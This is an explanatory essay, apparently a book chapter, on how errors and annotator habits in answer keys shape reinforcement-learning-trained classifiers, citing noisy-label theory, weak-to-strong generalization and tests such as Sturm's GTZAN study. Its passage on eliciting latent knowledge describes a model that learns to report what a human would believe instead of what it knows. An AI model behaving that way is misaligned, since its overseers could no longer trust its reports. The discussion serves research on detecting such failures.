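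Another explanation is that the model could already produce most of the right answers. Liu and colleagues gave a fine-tuned model additional reinforcement learning, and its share of correct answers on a single attempt rose from 0.72 to 0.82. This brought it closer to the earlier version's score when that version had several attempts and any correct one counted. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly helps a model select good answers it could already give.

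On this account, the model started with a workable version of the shared concept of a violation and learned from a few hundred labels where Meta draws the line. However, it could learn one reviewer's odd boundary just as quickly. Individual habits would partly cancel out across tens of thousands of labels from many reviewers, but they are much less likely to do so across a few hundred labels from a small team.

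The explanations deteriorated when the reward depended on the final label. During training they shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, until the model wrote little more than "true" or "false". An exact-match reward gives a 1 to every text that ends in the right label, so it does nothing to preserve careful explanations. GRPO also may not preserve a variety of equally good texts. In the mathematical model in *Rate or Fate?* (2026), one correct way of answering eventually dominates the others unless they all start out exactly equal.

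Short answers may be enough for a moderator who only needs the verdict, but the reasons would help show whether a model applies a concept or has learned a habit. Models that had supervised fine-tuning first kept their orderly explanations, but these became less reliable. Liu and colleagues found that the models wrote plausible reasons for the stored label even when the moderation rules didn't support those reasons. A fluent explanation of why a press release is a presentation would therefore be weak evidence that the model had reached its answer by that reasoning.

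Liu and colleagues also rewarded explanations of a suitable length and had a judge score the reasoning against a list of criteria. On one task, these additions raised F1 from 0.49 to 0.61 for one model and from 0.47 to 0.60 for another, though with wide margins of error.

The models' confidence scores also clustered near 0 and 1, partly because of how Liu and colleagues measured confidence. The model usually states its conclusion while reasoning, so the final label is almost certain by the time the model writes it. Averaging the scores over several separate lines of reasoning moved some of them towards the middle. On one task, averaging over four samples was enough to catch an additional 5% of violations at a fixed precision of 90%.

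Averaging across lines of reasoning works only if they sometimes lead to different labels. If a policy had learned to call every press release a presentation, every line of reasoning would lead to that label, and the policy's average confidence would stay near 100% even though 45% of the annotators chose another one.

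## Random and systematic errors in the answer key

The annotators who wouldn't call the press release a presentation had defensible reasons. But answer keys also contain plain mistakes, and the tobacco test set has many. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied how mistaken labels affect a learner. Their results are encouraging when the mistakes are random, but much less so when they follow a pattern, as mistakes caused by an annotator's habits do. We will assume for now that every page, even a press release, has one correct label.

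### When mistakes cancel out

In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) imagine a customs official learning to recognise smugglers. During training, colleagues search every traveller and report who was smuggling. They sometimes miss contraband, or find contraband that somebody else hid in an innocent person's luggage. Each report is wrong with the same probability η, whatever the traveller looks like.

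From a fixed list of possible rules, the official picks the one that contradicts the fewest reports. A rule that misjudges a share d of travellers contradicts a report when the rule is wrong and the report right, or the other way round. The expected share of contradictions is:

d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η)

The correct rule has d = 0, so it contradicts a share η of the reports. If η is below one half, every other rule contradicts a larger share, so the official can identify the correct rule given enough examples. When 20% of reports are wrong, the correct rule contradicts 20% of them and a rule that misjudges one traveller in ten contradicts 26%. When 40% are wrong, the figures are 40% and 42%. The official can still tell the two rules apart, but Angluin and Laird's guarantee requires nine times as many examples as it does when 20% are wrong.

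Annotators may also make one kind of mistake more often than another. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) lets the error rate depend on the true class. Let ρ₊ be the share of news articles that annotators file elsewhere, and ρ₋ the share of other pages that they wrongly file as news articles. The two rates must add up to less than 1. According to *Peer Loss Functions* (2019), this means that the noisy labels correlate positively with the true ones.

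Unequal rates do change which classifier fits the labels best. With correct labels, the best classifier answers "news article" whenever that is more than 50% likely, given what is on the page. With noisy labels, the threshold moves to:

(1/2 − ρ₋) / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

If annotators mislabel news articles and other pages at the same rate, a classifier trained on their labels still calls a page a news article when the probability that it is one exceeds 50%. But if they put 40% of news articles in other categories and never label other pages as news articles, this threshold rises to 0.5/0.6, or 83%, and the classifier misses many of the less typical news articles. Natarajan and colleagues proved that weighting the classifier's mistakes restores the 50% threshold. In this example, a mistake on a page labelled "news article" would get a weight of 0.7 and a mistake on any other page a weight of 0.3.

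These guarantees assume that the chance of an error depends only on a page's true class. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) notes that much of the earlier theory shares this assumption. Suppose press releases make up 5% of a collection and should be labeled "news article", but one office labels them all "presentation". Only 5% of the key is wrong, but the error rate on press releases is 100%, so the rule that best fits the key labels every press release a presentation. More examples from the same office would only reinforce that rule.

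Angluin and Laird contrast their result with work on malicious errors, where an adversary chooses the erroneous examples. In that setting, the error rate limits the accuracy that any learner can guarantee. The office's habit isn't malicious, but it has a similar effect. Wrong labels on 5% of the pages produce a rule that is wrong on 5% of the pages.

### How label errors weaken the reward

In reinforcement learning, a wrong label affects the model through the rewards. A false positive rewards a wrong rollout, and a false negative withholds the reward from a correct one. If a is the share of wrong rollouts that get the reward and b the share of correct rollouts that don't, a correct rollout earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a. The difference is:

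J = 1 − a − b

Youden's index, J, is the rate at which a verifier accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. *Rate or Fate?* shows that under GRPO, the average advantage of correct rollouts exceeds that of wrong ones by J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards.

If a key has two categories and 20% of its labels are wrong at random, correct rollouts get 0 and wrong ones get 1 on the mislabelled pages. Then a and b are both 0.2, and J is 0.6, the same factor, 1 − 2η, as in the customs example. If the policy is right half the time, the average advantage is +0.6 instead of +1 for a correct rollout and −0.6 instead of −1 for a wrong one. The errors weaken the training signal more as the policy improves. At 90% accuracy, the gap between the two averages is 1.37, which is 59% smaller than the 3.33 a perfect key would give.

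Having more categories reduces the effect of random slips. With 16 categories, a random slip is equally likely to produce any of 15 wrong labels, so it matches a particular wrong answer only one time in 15. The false-positive rate falls to about 0.013, and J rises to 0.79. However, annotators' mistakes are seldom spread so evenly. If they always choose the same wrong category that the model does, J falls back to 0.6.

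When J is positive, *Rate or Fate?* predicts that the policy eventually becomes as accurate as it would with perfect rewards, but needs more steps, about twice as many at J = 0.5. At J = 0 the rewards don't push it toward either right or wrong answers, and below 0 it learns the wrong ones. Experiments with a small model that wrote Python programs showed the predicted change at zero. But real training runs can end before the policy catches up. Gupta and Joshi report that at J = 0.3 these models finished at 16.0 points when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards.

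Anyone who knows a and b can replace each reward r with (r − a)/J, which averages 1 for correct rollouts and 0 for wrong ones. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) develops a correction for random errors of this kind. The correction recovers the average update of a clean reward exactly in a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and approximately in GRPO itself.

The theory assumes that each reward has its own independent chance of being wrong. In an answer key, a wrong label stays wrong for all eight rollouts and every later pass through the data, so errors can cancel only across different pages. That may be enough if most similar pages have correct labels, but it doesn't correct an error that all similar pages share.

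### Why the experiments disagree

Some researchers have concluded that RLVR works well despite wrong rewards, and others that wrong labels do serious damage. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, a test of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 75.85% without the flips. Another team trained a model on labels that were supposedly all wrong, and the model came within 5% of the result for correct labels.

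Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, looked more closely at that team's labels, which were language model answers that a checker had rejected. Of 20 they examined, 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but the original key listed only one, and in other cases the checker had rejected a correct answer because it was written in a different notation. Zhu and Kang used OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro to list the valid answers to each problem and a second model to compare them with the labels, then checked samples by hand. They removed 16.4% of the labels because these were correct.

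They then trained the same model on the 12,769 problems whose labels really were wrong. It scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than a model trained on correct labels, and did about as well as a model rewarded just for putting an answer in a box, right or wrong. Averaged over five mathematics tests, the loss grew from 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong to 9.8 points when all of them were.

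The errors in this experiment were artificial, so Zhu and Kang also studied BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with the database queries that answer them. They reviewed 600 items and corrected 372, or 62%. Five models trained on the original items were 5.7 to 12.1% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones. One author proposed each correction and another checked it, with only two conflicts to resolve. Most of the original labels they corrected were therefore mistakes that informed people could agree on, unlike the labels on press releases.

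Gupta and Joshi attribute the conflicting findings to different kinds of error. A random flip is unrelated to what the model tends to answer, whereas the wrong labels in Zhu and Kang's mathematics experiment came from the model's own mistakes. The model could easily repeat those mistakes, and its average reward during training was 149% higher than with correct labels. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop". They also tried a correction designed for random errors, using the true error rates, but it didn't consistently improve on ordinary GRPO.

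The type of error doesn't explain everything, though. A Llama model in the survey collapsed when researchers flipped 30% of the rewards, although the theory predicts only slower learning at J = 0.4. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared models and subjects more systematically. They replaced correct labels with the model's most common wrong answer. With up to 30% wrong labels, most models did nearly as well as with a clean key. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science even at 70%, but Llama models got worse at 50% and above, as did a Qwen model on graph problems.

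This tolerance can be reconciled with Zhu and Kang's results, because a model can improve a great deal on its starting score and still finish several points below where it would have with correct labels. Rahman and colleagues emphasise the improvement, while Zhu and Kang emphasise the shortfall.

Rahman and colleagues attribute the differences between models largely to what they learned before reinforcement learning. One Llama model's training reward rose almost equally fast regardless of how many labels were wrong, which suggests that it was memorising them. Another Llama model, which had been given extra training on mathematical texts and worked solutions, still learned when 70% of the labels were wrong. By the same reasoning, a language model trained on many letters and news articles should resist random label errors on typical examples of both. That training is less likely to help with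 press releases, because the people who wrote the training texts may also have disagreed about how to classify a press release.

The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen models, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Gupta and Joshi add that one popular Qwen model could complete the text of more than half of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60%. Its training data probably included many of these problems, which would make almost any reward look effective.

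### Errors that follow a pattern

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested whether the pattern of errors matters. They chose arithmetic problems, which a program can check perfectly, and built errors into the checker. Some errors were random, while others were systematic, meaning that they depended on a property of the answer, such as its format or its distance from the correct number.

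Random errors mostly delayed learning. Systematic false negatives had a similar effect, because a model whose correct answers were repeatedly marked wrong in one format stopped using that format and continued to learn. Systematic false positives did more damage. In some runs, accuracy rose but levelled off well below the level reached with a perfect checker, and in others it fell almost to zero. The outcome depended largely on how often the model initially showed the wrongly rewarded behaviour, and on whether that behaviour usually accompanied correct answers or interfered with them.

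A checker's error rate before training was a poor guide to how well the trained models performed. In one experiment, Egashira and colleagues used a checker that accepted wrong numbers if they were close enough to the right one. They then halved the accepted range so that only errors in one direction passed. The new checker made fewer mistakes, but the models trained with it did worse, probably because every error now pushed them in the same direction. An annotator's habit also causes errors in one direction, so a low overall error rate in an answer key is limited reassurance.

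The comparison is limited because a model can't make a stored label match by changing the format of its answer. Gupta and Joshi therefore treat wrong labels separately from errors that a model can learn to trigger. They conclude that wrong labels tend to reduce accuracy gradually, and that some persistent errors do little harm.

The tests for a programming task may accept a particular wrong program, and they will accept it every time. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models with the tasks' original tests, about three per task, and with a separate set of about a hundred per task. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the models trained with them were only 0.20 points worse on new tasks. The data make a gap of more than 0.75 points unlikely. Zhang limits this finding to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters trained for 400 steps.

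A model could generalize more from an office's habit than from these faulty tests. In the largest group of errors that Zhang examined, the tests had rewarded 55 different wrong programs, so there was no obvious common trick to learn. Filing press releases as presentations is a general rule, and a model can tell from the page when it applies. It could learn the rule from some press releases and use it on all the others. Neither Zhang nor Egashira and colleagues tested this sort of error, so it is unknown how quickly a model would learn it. The customs example suggests that a model would eventually learn the habit, because the rule that includes it contradicts the fewest labels.

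### Wrong labels that the model can produce

A wrong label can mislead GRPO only if one of the rollouts matches it. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes active from inactive wrong labels. A wrong label is inactive if the model never produces it. All rollouts on the item then get 0, which wastes computing time but teaches the model nothing false. A wrong label is active if the model sometimes produces it, and training then makes the model more likely to do so.

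They trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on 800 mathematics problems. For inactive labels they used strings that the model was very unlikely to write, and for active ones they used wrong answers from its current rollouts. The table gives the average scores on six mathematics tests and three broader tests of science and general knowledge:

| Share of wrong labels | Mathematics, inactive | Mathematics, active | Broader tests, inactive | Broader tests, active |
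|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 | 58.0 | 52.6 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 | 57.2 | 49.1 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 | 54.7 | 46.7 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 | 51.8 | 25.8 |

Before training, the model scored 24.8 in mathematics and 27.7 on the broader tests. It still improved considerably with 90% inactive labels, though only 80 problems had a usable label, but it finished below its starting scores with 90% active labels. At error rates between 30% and 70%, the two kinds of error had similar effects in mathematics, but active labels did clearly more harm on the broader tests.

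Labels that a model rarely matches can still harm its performance if the answer key contains no better labels. When Zhu and Kang labeled every problem with a random number, the model's performance fell below its level before training.

In open-ended mathematics, a wrong label could be any of countless numbers or expressions, most of which a model will never write. The prompt for a document classifier usually lists all the categories, so a model choosing among 16 can produce nearly every wrong label, though some much more readily than others. If the cigarette company's press release were mislabeled "invoice", the label would probably match hardly any rollouts and have almost no effect. But two of the eight rollouts answered "news article", so training would strongly reinforce that answer if it were the label.

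Disputed labels are likely to be active, because a model trained on a wide range of text will sometimes choose a label that some experts defend. Experiments that put arbitrary numbers or impossible answers in a mathematics key may understate the harm from errors in a key of document types. Experiments that use the model's own frequent mistakes, such as those by Zhu and Kang and by Rahman and colleagues, offer a closer comparison.

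### Letting the model correct the key

Yang and colleagues also noticed that early in training, the model's most common answer became more accurate even on problems with wrong labels. With half the labels wrong, that answer was right on over 60% of the correctly labeled problems and over 60% of the mislabeled ones. Learning from the correct labels evidently carried over to the mislabeled problems.

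Their method, online label refinement, uses these answers to repair the key. After each pass through the data, the program records the most common answer to every problem and its share of the rollouts. After the first few passes, it replaces the stored label with the model's most common answer if that answer's share has been rising and it has also been the most common answer over the whole history. With 50% active wrong labels, refinement raised the average mathematics score from 35.5 to 41.9. More than 90% of the answers that met both conditions were correct.

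The supporting proof assumes that the model starts out more likely to give the correct answer than the wrong label. This is reasonable for problems the model can nearly solve, but applying it to a press release requires somebody to decide which answer is correct.

Suppose the key labels a press release "news article", but the model answers "presentation" in 4, 5, 5, 6 and 7 of its eight rollouts over five successive passes. The share of "presentation" answers rises by about 0.09 per pass, above the threshold of 0.05 that worked best in most of Yang and colleagues' tests, so the program changes the label to "presentation". This improves the key if "news article" was a slip, but if it was an annotator's considered view, the program has replaced that view with the model's own majority answer. The Dawid–Skene method also tends to treat minority labels as errors, but it takes its majority from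 several people rather than from repeated samples of a single model.

Refinement would probably not correct a consistent labelling habit. If an office filed all its press releases as presentations, training would make "presentation" the model's most common answer, and the program would keep those labels. It would remove the few labels that broke the pattern, whether they were slips or dissenting judgements. The key would become more consistent and the model's pass rate would rise, even if the office's habit was wrong.

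Some researchers go further and drop the key, rewarding whichever answer is most common among the rollouts. In one mathematics experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, only 37% of the majority answers were right at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were correct because wrong answers varied so much that they rarely matched a wrong majority. This protection is much weaker when answers come from a short list of categories. If the right label is "news article" and six of eight rollouts answer "presentation", all six earn a reward they shouldn't. Even without such a short list, Rahman and colleagues found that majority voting worked only for models with special training in mathematics. One model without that training improved for a while, then collapsed as it converged on a single output.

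### The missing standard

All these findings depend on knowing the right answer. Angluin and Laird assume that a correct rule exists, and Zhu and Kang could measure the harm from errors only after correcting them. Egashira and colleagues chose a task with a perfect checker because most of their measurements required one. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, an error is a departure from the reward the designer intended. They acknowledge that this intention is "already a choice", since a designer might care about sound reasoning as well as the final answer.

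With a disputed category, that choice can reverse the result. A key might label 70 of 100 similar press releases "presentation" and the other 30 "news article", with nothing on the pages to explain the difference. If "presentation" is correct, 30% of these labels are wrong and J is 0.4, so training teaches the right answer, but a little slowly. If "news article" is correct, 70% are wrong and J is −0.4, so the same training teaches the wrong answer.

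A third person might accept either label. By that standard, a model is right whichever one it gives, even after the exact-match reward has trained it to stop using one of them.

The answer key, the training and the finished model are the same in all three cases. Anyone who says that the model has learned an error has to name the standard it departs from, such as the library's own filing practice or the usage of journalists at the time.

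## Telling the annotator's habits from the shared concept

Another possible standard is the usage that competent annotators share. By that standard, a model trained on one person's labels makes a mistake if it learns that person's habits along with the concept. A high reward doesn't rule this out, because a model that has learned both can get a higher reward than one that has learned only the concept.

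### Why the reward favours the habit

Suppose an annotator sorts 1,000 pages into letters and memos, and competent colleagues would agree with 900 of the labels. The other 100 are letters with a subject line, which the annotator files as memos because memos have subject lines. The colleagues would file them as letters because each opens with "Dear Sir" and ends with "Yours faithfully".

A policy that has learned only the shared concept answers "letter" on those 100 pages and gets no reward there, so its average reward is 0.90. Learning the habit as well raises the average to 1.00, and the policy can apply the habit to new pages because the subject line is visible. GRPO reinforces the habit as long as some rollouts on such pages answer "memo".

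Suppose instead that the annotator has no such habit but mislabels 100 pages at random. On a new page, the concept's label matches the annotator's with probability 0.90, and the other label with probability 0.10. No policy can average more than 0.90 on new pages, and a policy that has learned only the concept reaches that limit.

In both cases colleagues would reject 10% of the labels, and Youden's index for the whole answer key is about 0.8. But in the first case the index is −1 on letters with a subject line, so only wrong rollouts earn the reward on those letters.

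Because an exact-match reward favours the most common label, training teaches the habit even if the annotator follows it only slightly more than half the time. Dividing the labelling among several people can therefore help. If three annotators each label a random third of the pages and only one has the habit, about two thirds of the letters with a subject line get the label "letter", and the policy does best by ignoring the habit. This no longer works if something on the page indicates who labelled it. For example, if each annotator labelled a different company's files, a policy could apply the habit only to letters with one company's letterhead and earn 1.00 again.

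Statisticians would call this an identification problem, because two explanations fit the same data. Labeling letters with a subject line as memos may be the annotator's personal habit, or everyone may regard such letters as memos. More labels from the same person would confirm the rule without showing whether anyone else follows it.

### Evidence that models learn annotators' habits

Computational linguists used to treat a kappa of 0.8 as a sign that labels were good enough to use, and 0.67 as tolerable. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, tested this rule on simulated data whose true labels they knew. They generated 3,000 items with five possible labels and corrupted the labels to imitate a human annotator. They then trained a neural network on 2,000 of the corrupted items and tested it on the other 1,000, against both the corrupted labels and the true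 ones.

When the simulated annotator made random mistakes, the network was better than the ordinary test suggested, because it often gave the right label where the annotator was wrong. When the annotator overused the rarest label, the network learned to overuse it too, and at low kappas the ordinary test gave too high a score. The scores were inflated only below a kappa of about 0.55 if the items' features predicted the true labels very strongly. If the features predicted them weakly, the scores could be inflated even above 0.8, so they can be too high even for a dataset that passes the usual agreement threshold.

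Reidsma and Carletta recommend examining only the items on which two annotators disagree. If the disagreements are random, one annotator's labels on those items shouldn't help to predict the other's. If one annotator often labels rhetorical questions as yes/no questions, a correlation between their labels may appear. The test needs at least three categories, because with only two, one annotator's label on a disputed item always determines the other's. It also can't detect a habit that both annotators share, since they don't disagree on the items it affects. Artstein, in a chapter on annotator agreement, warns that a single coefficient for a whole dataset can hide differences between individuals.

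Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, looked for such habits in three real datasets. Annotators had written questions for two of them, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. For the third, MNLI, they had written sentences that followed from a given sentence, contradicted it or did neither. The researchers trained BERT, an early language model, with and without a code that identified the annotator:

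| Dataset | Annotators | Accuracy without the code | Accuracy with the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 84 | 52.2% | 56.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 132 | 53.6% | 55.3% |
| MNLI | 380 | 82.9% | 84.5% |

The gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance, but the other two are unlikely to be. A model could often identify the annotator even without the code. When Geva and colleagues trained BERT to predict who wrote each example, its F1 scores for the five most productive CommonsenseQA annotators were between 0.76 and 0.91. On MNLI, all five scores were below 0.5.

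They then tested models on examples from annotators whose work wasn't in the training data. On OpenBookQA, accuracy for all five groups of new annotators was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random test set of the same size. On the other two datasets, accuracy fell for only about half of the groups.

Some annotators may write harder questions. To check this, Geva and colleagues moved 10–30% of an annotator's examples from the test set to the training set. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on the remaining examples rose quickly by 10 to 20 points, which would be surprising if those examples were just difficult. On MNLI, accuracy hardly changed, possibly because that dataset is much larger and relies less on a few prolific annotators.

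These annotators wrote the examples, so the text contained their favourite words and phrases. Someone who only labels an old business letter leaves no such traces in it. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that models can exploit an annotator's identity than that they will detect it from a scanned page, where they would need an indirect clue, such as the company letterhead in the example above.

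### What the model already knows

A current language model's pretraining includes many letters, memos and discussions of both before it is trained on any labels. The category's name alone therefore provides some information about what belongs in it, which may be why Meta's moderation models needed only a few hundred examples. If this prior knowledge is strong enough, a model might learn what the annotator was trying to label without copying all of their mistakes.

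Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this idea at OpenAI. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model, the student, on the small model's imperfect labels. They compared the student with its supervisor and with a large model trained on correct labels, which they used as the ceiling:

share of the gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

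If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap. On a set of 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its supervisor was at the level of GPT-2. Adding a training term that encouraged the student to be confident in its own answers, even when the supervisor disagreed, raised this to nearly 80%. When the models had to predict which chatbot answers people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

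The students' rate of agreement with the supervisor was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which is possible only if they copied some of its errors. On the chatbot task, students much larger than their supervisors often improved at first and then got worse before finishing one pass through the training data. But larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones.

A small model's errors come mainly from its limited ability, though, and may be hard for another model to predict, whereas an annotator's habit can be a very simple rule. Burns and colleagues compared kinds of error by corrupting correct labels in several ways at the same error rate. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training. When the wrong labels were all on the longest examples, students learned the error much faster. In the most extreme test, the researchers wrote the supervisor's answer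 into the prompt, and the students recovered only 0.2% of the gap, compared with about 20% on the original tasks.

Filing letters with a subject line as memos is more like the error on long examples than a small model's confusion, so the recovery of 50% or 80% probably overstates how well a model would avoid learning such a habit. The experiments also trained the students with supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning.

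Burns and colleagues mention two other limits. Their student models had been trained on plenty of text written by capable humans, so the right answers may have been unusually easy to bring out. That is less of a problem here, because we want the model to draw on how people use words like "letter". The second limit, which is more serious for answer keys, is that language models may be better at imitating people than at imitating small models, since their training text is full of human behaviour.

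### Why students don't copy everything

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) groups existing explanations for the students' success into three kinds. The student may be able to represent more than its supervisor, its training may include stronger regularization (a restraint on how closely it fits the labels), or training may stop before it has learned all the errors. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes a theory for cases in which the student can't fit the supervisor's mistakes at all. These mechanisms offer little protection against a habit based on subject lines, because a large model can easily represent the rule and would probably learn it early.

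A result that *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) credits to Charikar and colleagues makes the difficulty clearer:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − (misfit − ε)

The misfit measures how far the student's answers differ from the supervisor's labels, and ε is a remainder that is small under favourable conditions. A student that reproduces every label earns the maximum exact-match reward, but its misfit is zero, so the formula guarantees no improvement. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) therefore recommends that developers avoid training the student for too long.

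The kind of errors a supervisor makes also matters. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) studied simple, linear students, which inherit the supervisor errors they can represent and filter out the rest. In one example, two groups of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but a student ends up with an error of 3 when it learns from one group and 6 when it learns from the other. Choosing annotators by accuracy alone could therefore produce a worse student.

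*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) examines supervisors that rely on a misleading cue. In a standard example, a model learns to tell cows from camels partly by the background, because most cows are pictured in pastures and most camels in deserts. The theory predicts that a student given enough examples will improve on its supervisor if unusual backgrounds are equally common in both models' training data. If the proportions differ, the student may fail to improve on its supervisor even with unlimited examples, and its advantage tends to shrink as the difference grows.

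Answer keys can easily mix an annotator's habits with the shared concept. An annotator might learn to sort documents in an office where few letters have subject lines and then label a collection where many do. Liu, Dong and Lei achieved large improvements by retraining the student model on the examples it was most confident about. That could remove a habit if the model is confident in the shared concept, but if it has already learned the habit thoroughly, retraining would probably reinforce it.

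### Learning to predict the annotator

Two years before the OpenAI experiments, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) described how a model might learn to report what a person would believe instead of what it has worked out itself. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond. The system predicts what a camera will show, and people train it to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. If someone replaced the diamond with a fake that looks the same on camera, the system might have the information to detect this, but a person watching the video would not.

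The system could answer by translating its own understanding into human terms, a method Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator. The human simulator instead works out what a person would conclude from the video. If the people who provide the training answers are always right, both methods give the same answers during training, so those answers don't favour honesty. If the people ever make a mistake, the human simulator fits the training data better because it copies the mistake.

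The letters with a subject line have the same effect. A policy that predicts the annotator's label earns 1.00, while one that predicts whether the text is a letter earns 0.90. Christiano and colleagues wanted a training method that would work even in the worst case, so their argument doesn't show how often real models become human simulators. The OpenAI experiments suggest that this depends heavily on how easy the supervisor's errors are to predict.

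Changing the training objective to discourage human simulators has proved difficult. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss proposals to reward answers that vary more or depend more closely on the model's internal state. A human simulator could earn these rewards by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among the conclusions a person might reach.

The comparison with genres is limited because the diamond is either there or it isn't, whatever anyone believes, whereas on Miller's account a genre exists because a community recognises it. Predicting what competent members of that community would say may therefore be the best way to apply the concept. It would be a mistake to predict only what the person who happened to label the page would say. A model can't learn to tell the community's judgment from the annotator's using one annotator's labels alone,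 so a tester needs evidence from elsewhere.

### Testing with other annotators

The most direct evidence comes from other people's labels. Suppose that letters with a subject line again make up 10% of the new pages, except in the last row. The two policies would get these scores:

| Test | Concept only | Concept and habit |
|---|---|---|
| New pages, same annotator | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| New pages, an annotator without the habit | 1.00 | 0.90 |
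| New pages, a colleague with the same habit | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| A collection whose letters have no subject lines, same annotator | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Developers commonly hold out some pages from training and test on those. If the person who labelled the training pages also labelled the held-out ones, the test favours a policy that has learned that person's habits. Geva and colleagues therefore recommend that nobody contribute to both the training set and the test set.

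A tester who already suspects the subject line can work more efficiently by collecting second opinions only on letters that have one. The policies' scores on those pages are 0 and 1 instead of 0.90 and 1.00, so a few dozen pages would be enough to distinguish them. A tester with no particular feature in mind needs a larger sample and should look for groups of pages on which the model agrees with its own annotator and several others disagree.

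A model can score lower with new annotators even if it hasn't learned the old annotators' habits, because the new annotators might be careless or might have received harder pages. To rule out harder pages, the tester can have both groups label the same pages. To check for carelessness, the tester can ask the new annotators to label some pages again or to give their reasons.

### Testing with other sources

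A model can also learn to recognise where an item came from. *The GTZAN dataset* (Sturm, 2013) found this problem in a collection of 1,000 half-minute music excerpts in ten genres. At least 100 published works had used the collection, but Sturm found only five publications besides his own that gave any sign that someone had listened to the excerpts.

The 100 blues excerpts came from just nine artists, and more than a third of the reggae excerpts were by Bob Marley. The dataset also contained 50 exact repetitions. If Marley's songs are in both the training set and the test set, a system can identify much of the reggae by recognising Marley's voice or the sound of the recordings.

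Sturm therefore split the collection so that no artist was in both the training and test sets. The accuracy of five systems fell by between 7 and 25 points. The system that fell furthest had been second best, but it was now statistically indistinguishable from two much simpler systems. This contradicts the common defence that a flawed dataset can still rank systems because they are all tested on the same flawed data.

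Some of the drop may have a different cause. Bob Marley's music is a large part of what people mean by reggae, so a system trained without it also lacks many good examples of the genre. A document classifier may do badly on a new company's files because it relied on the old companies' letterheads, or because the new company writes unusual memos. A tester can compare these explanations by adding a few of the new company's files to the training set, much as Geva and colleagues did with their new annotators. A quick improvement would suggest that the files aren't inherently difficult, but it wouldn't show whether the model had learned a better concept or the new company's peculiarities.

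Sturm also looked for wrong labels. In earlier work he had judged labels against descriptions of what music in each genre is normally like, but for this study he used the tags that listeners on the website Last.fm had given to the songs and artists. He counted an excerpt as mislabelled if its tags fitted its category very poorly or fitted another one better. He estimated that a perfect system would agree with about 94.5% of GTZAN's labels, so a system that scored 98% might be worse than one that scored 94%. Similarly, the policy that earns 1.00 on the letters and memos is worse by the colleagues' standard than the one that earns 0.90.

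### Changing what shouldn't matter

Sturm has also proposed a test that doesn't need a second set of labels. The tester changes something that doesn't affect the genre for a human listener, such as the balance of high and low frequencies in a recording, and checks whether the system changes its answer. The test is meant to detect what Sturm calls "horses", systems that get the right answers for reasons that have nothing to do with the task. The name refers to Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to small, unconscious movements by its questioners.

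The most accurate of the five systems in the GTZAN study shows why good scores aren't enough. Classical music was one of its best categories, yet it labelled a Willie Nelson song as classical and the first movement of Tchaikovsky's Sixth Symphony as rock. In another experiment that Sturm mentions, a trained system composed music that it rated as highly typical of each genre, but listeners couldn't recognise the genres.

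For documents, a tester could erase the subject line from a letter and change nothing else. If the model's answer changes from "memo" to "letter", the subject line caused the change. The tester could also replace a letterhead, or cover the codes stamped on many of the tobacco industry's pages. An unchanged answer is less informative, because the model may be relying on other clues to the same habit.

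The tester has to decide in advance which features are irrelevant, and when categories are disputed, people may disagree about exactly that. Removing the press officer's telephone number from a cigarette company's press release might change the model's answer from "presentation" to "news article". An annotator who sorts by layout would say that the model had relied on an irrelevant feature, while one who cares about who wrote the text would say that it had used an important clue. The change would show that the model uses the number, but the annotators would still have to settle whether it should.

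### One observer's labels and another's books

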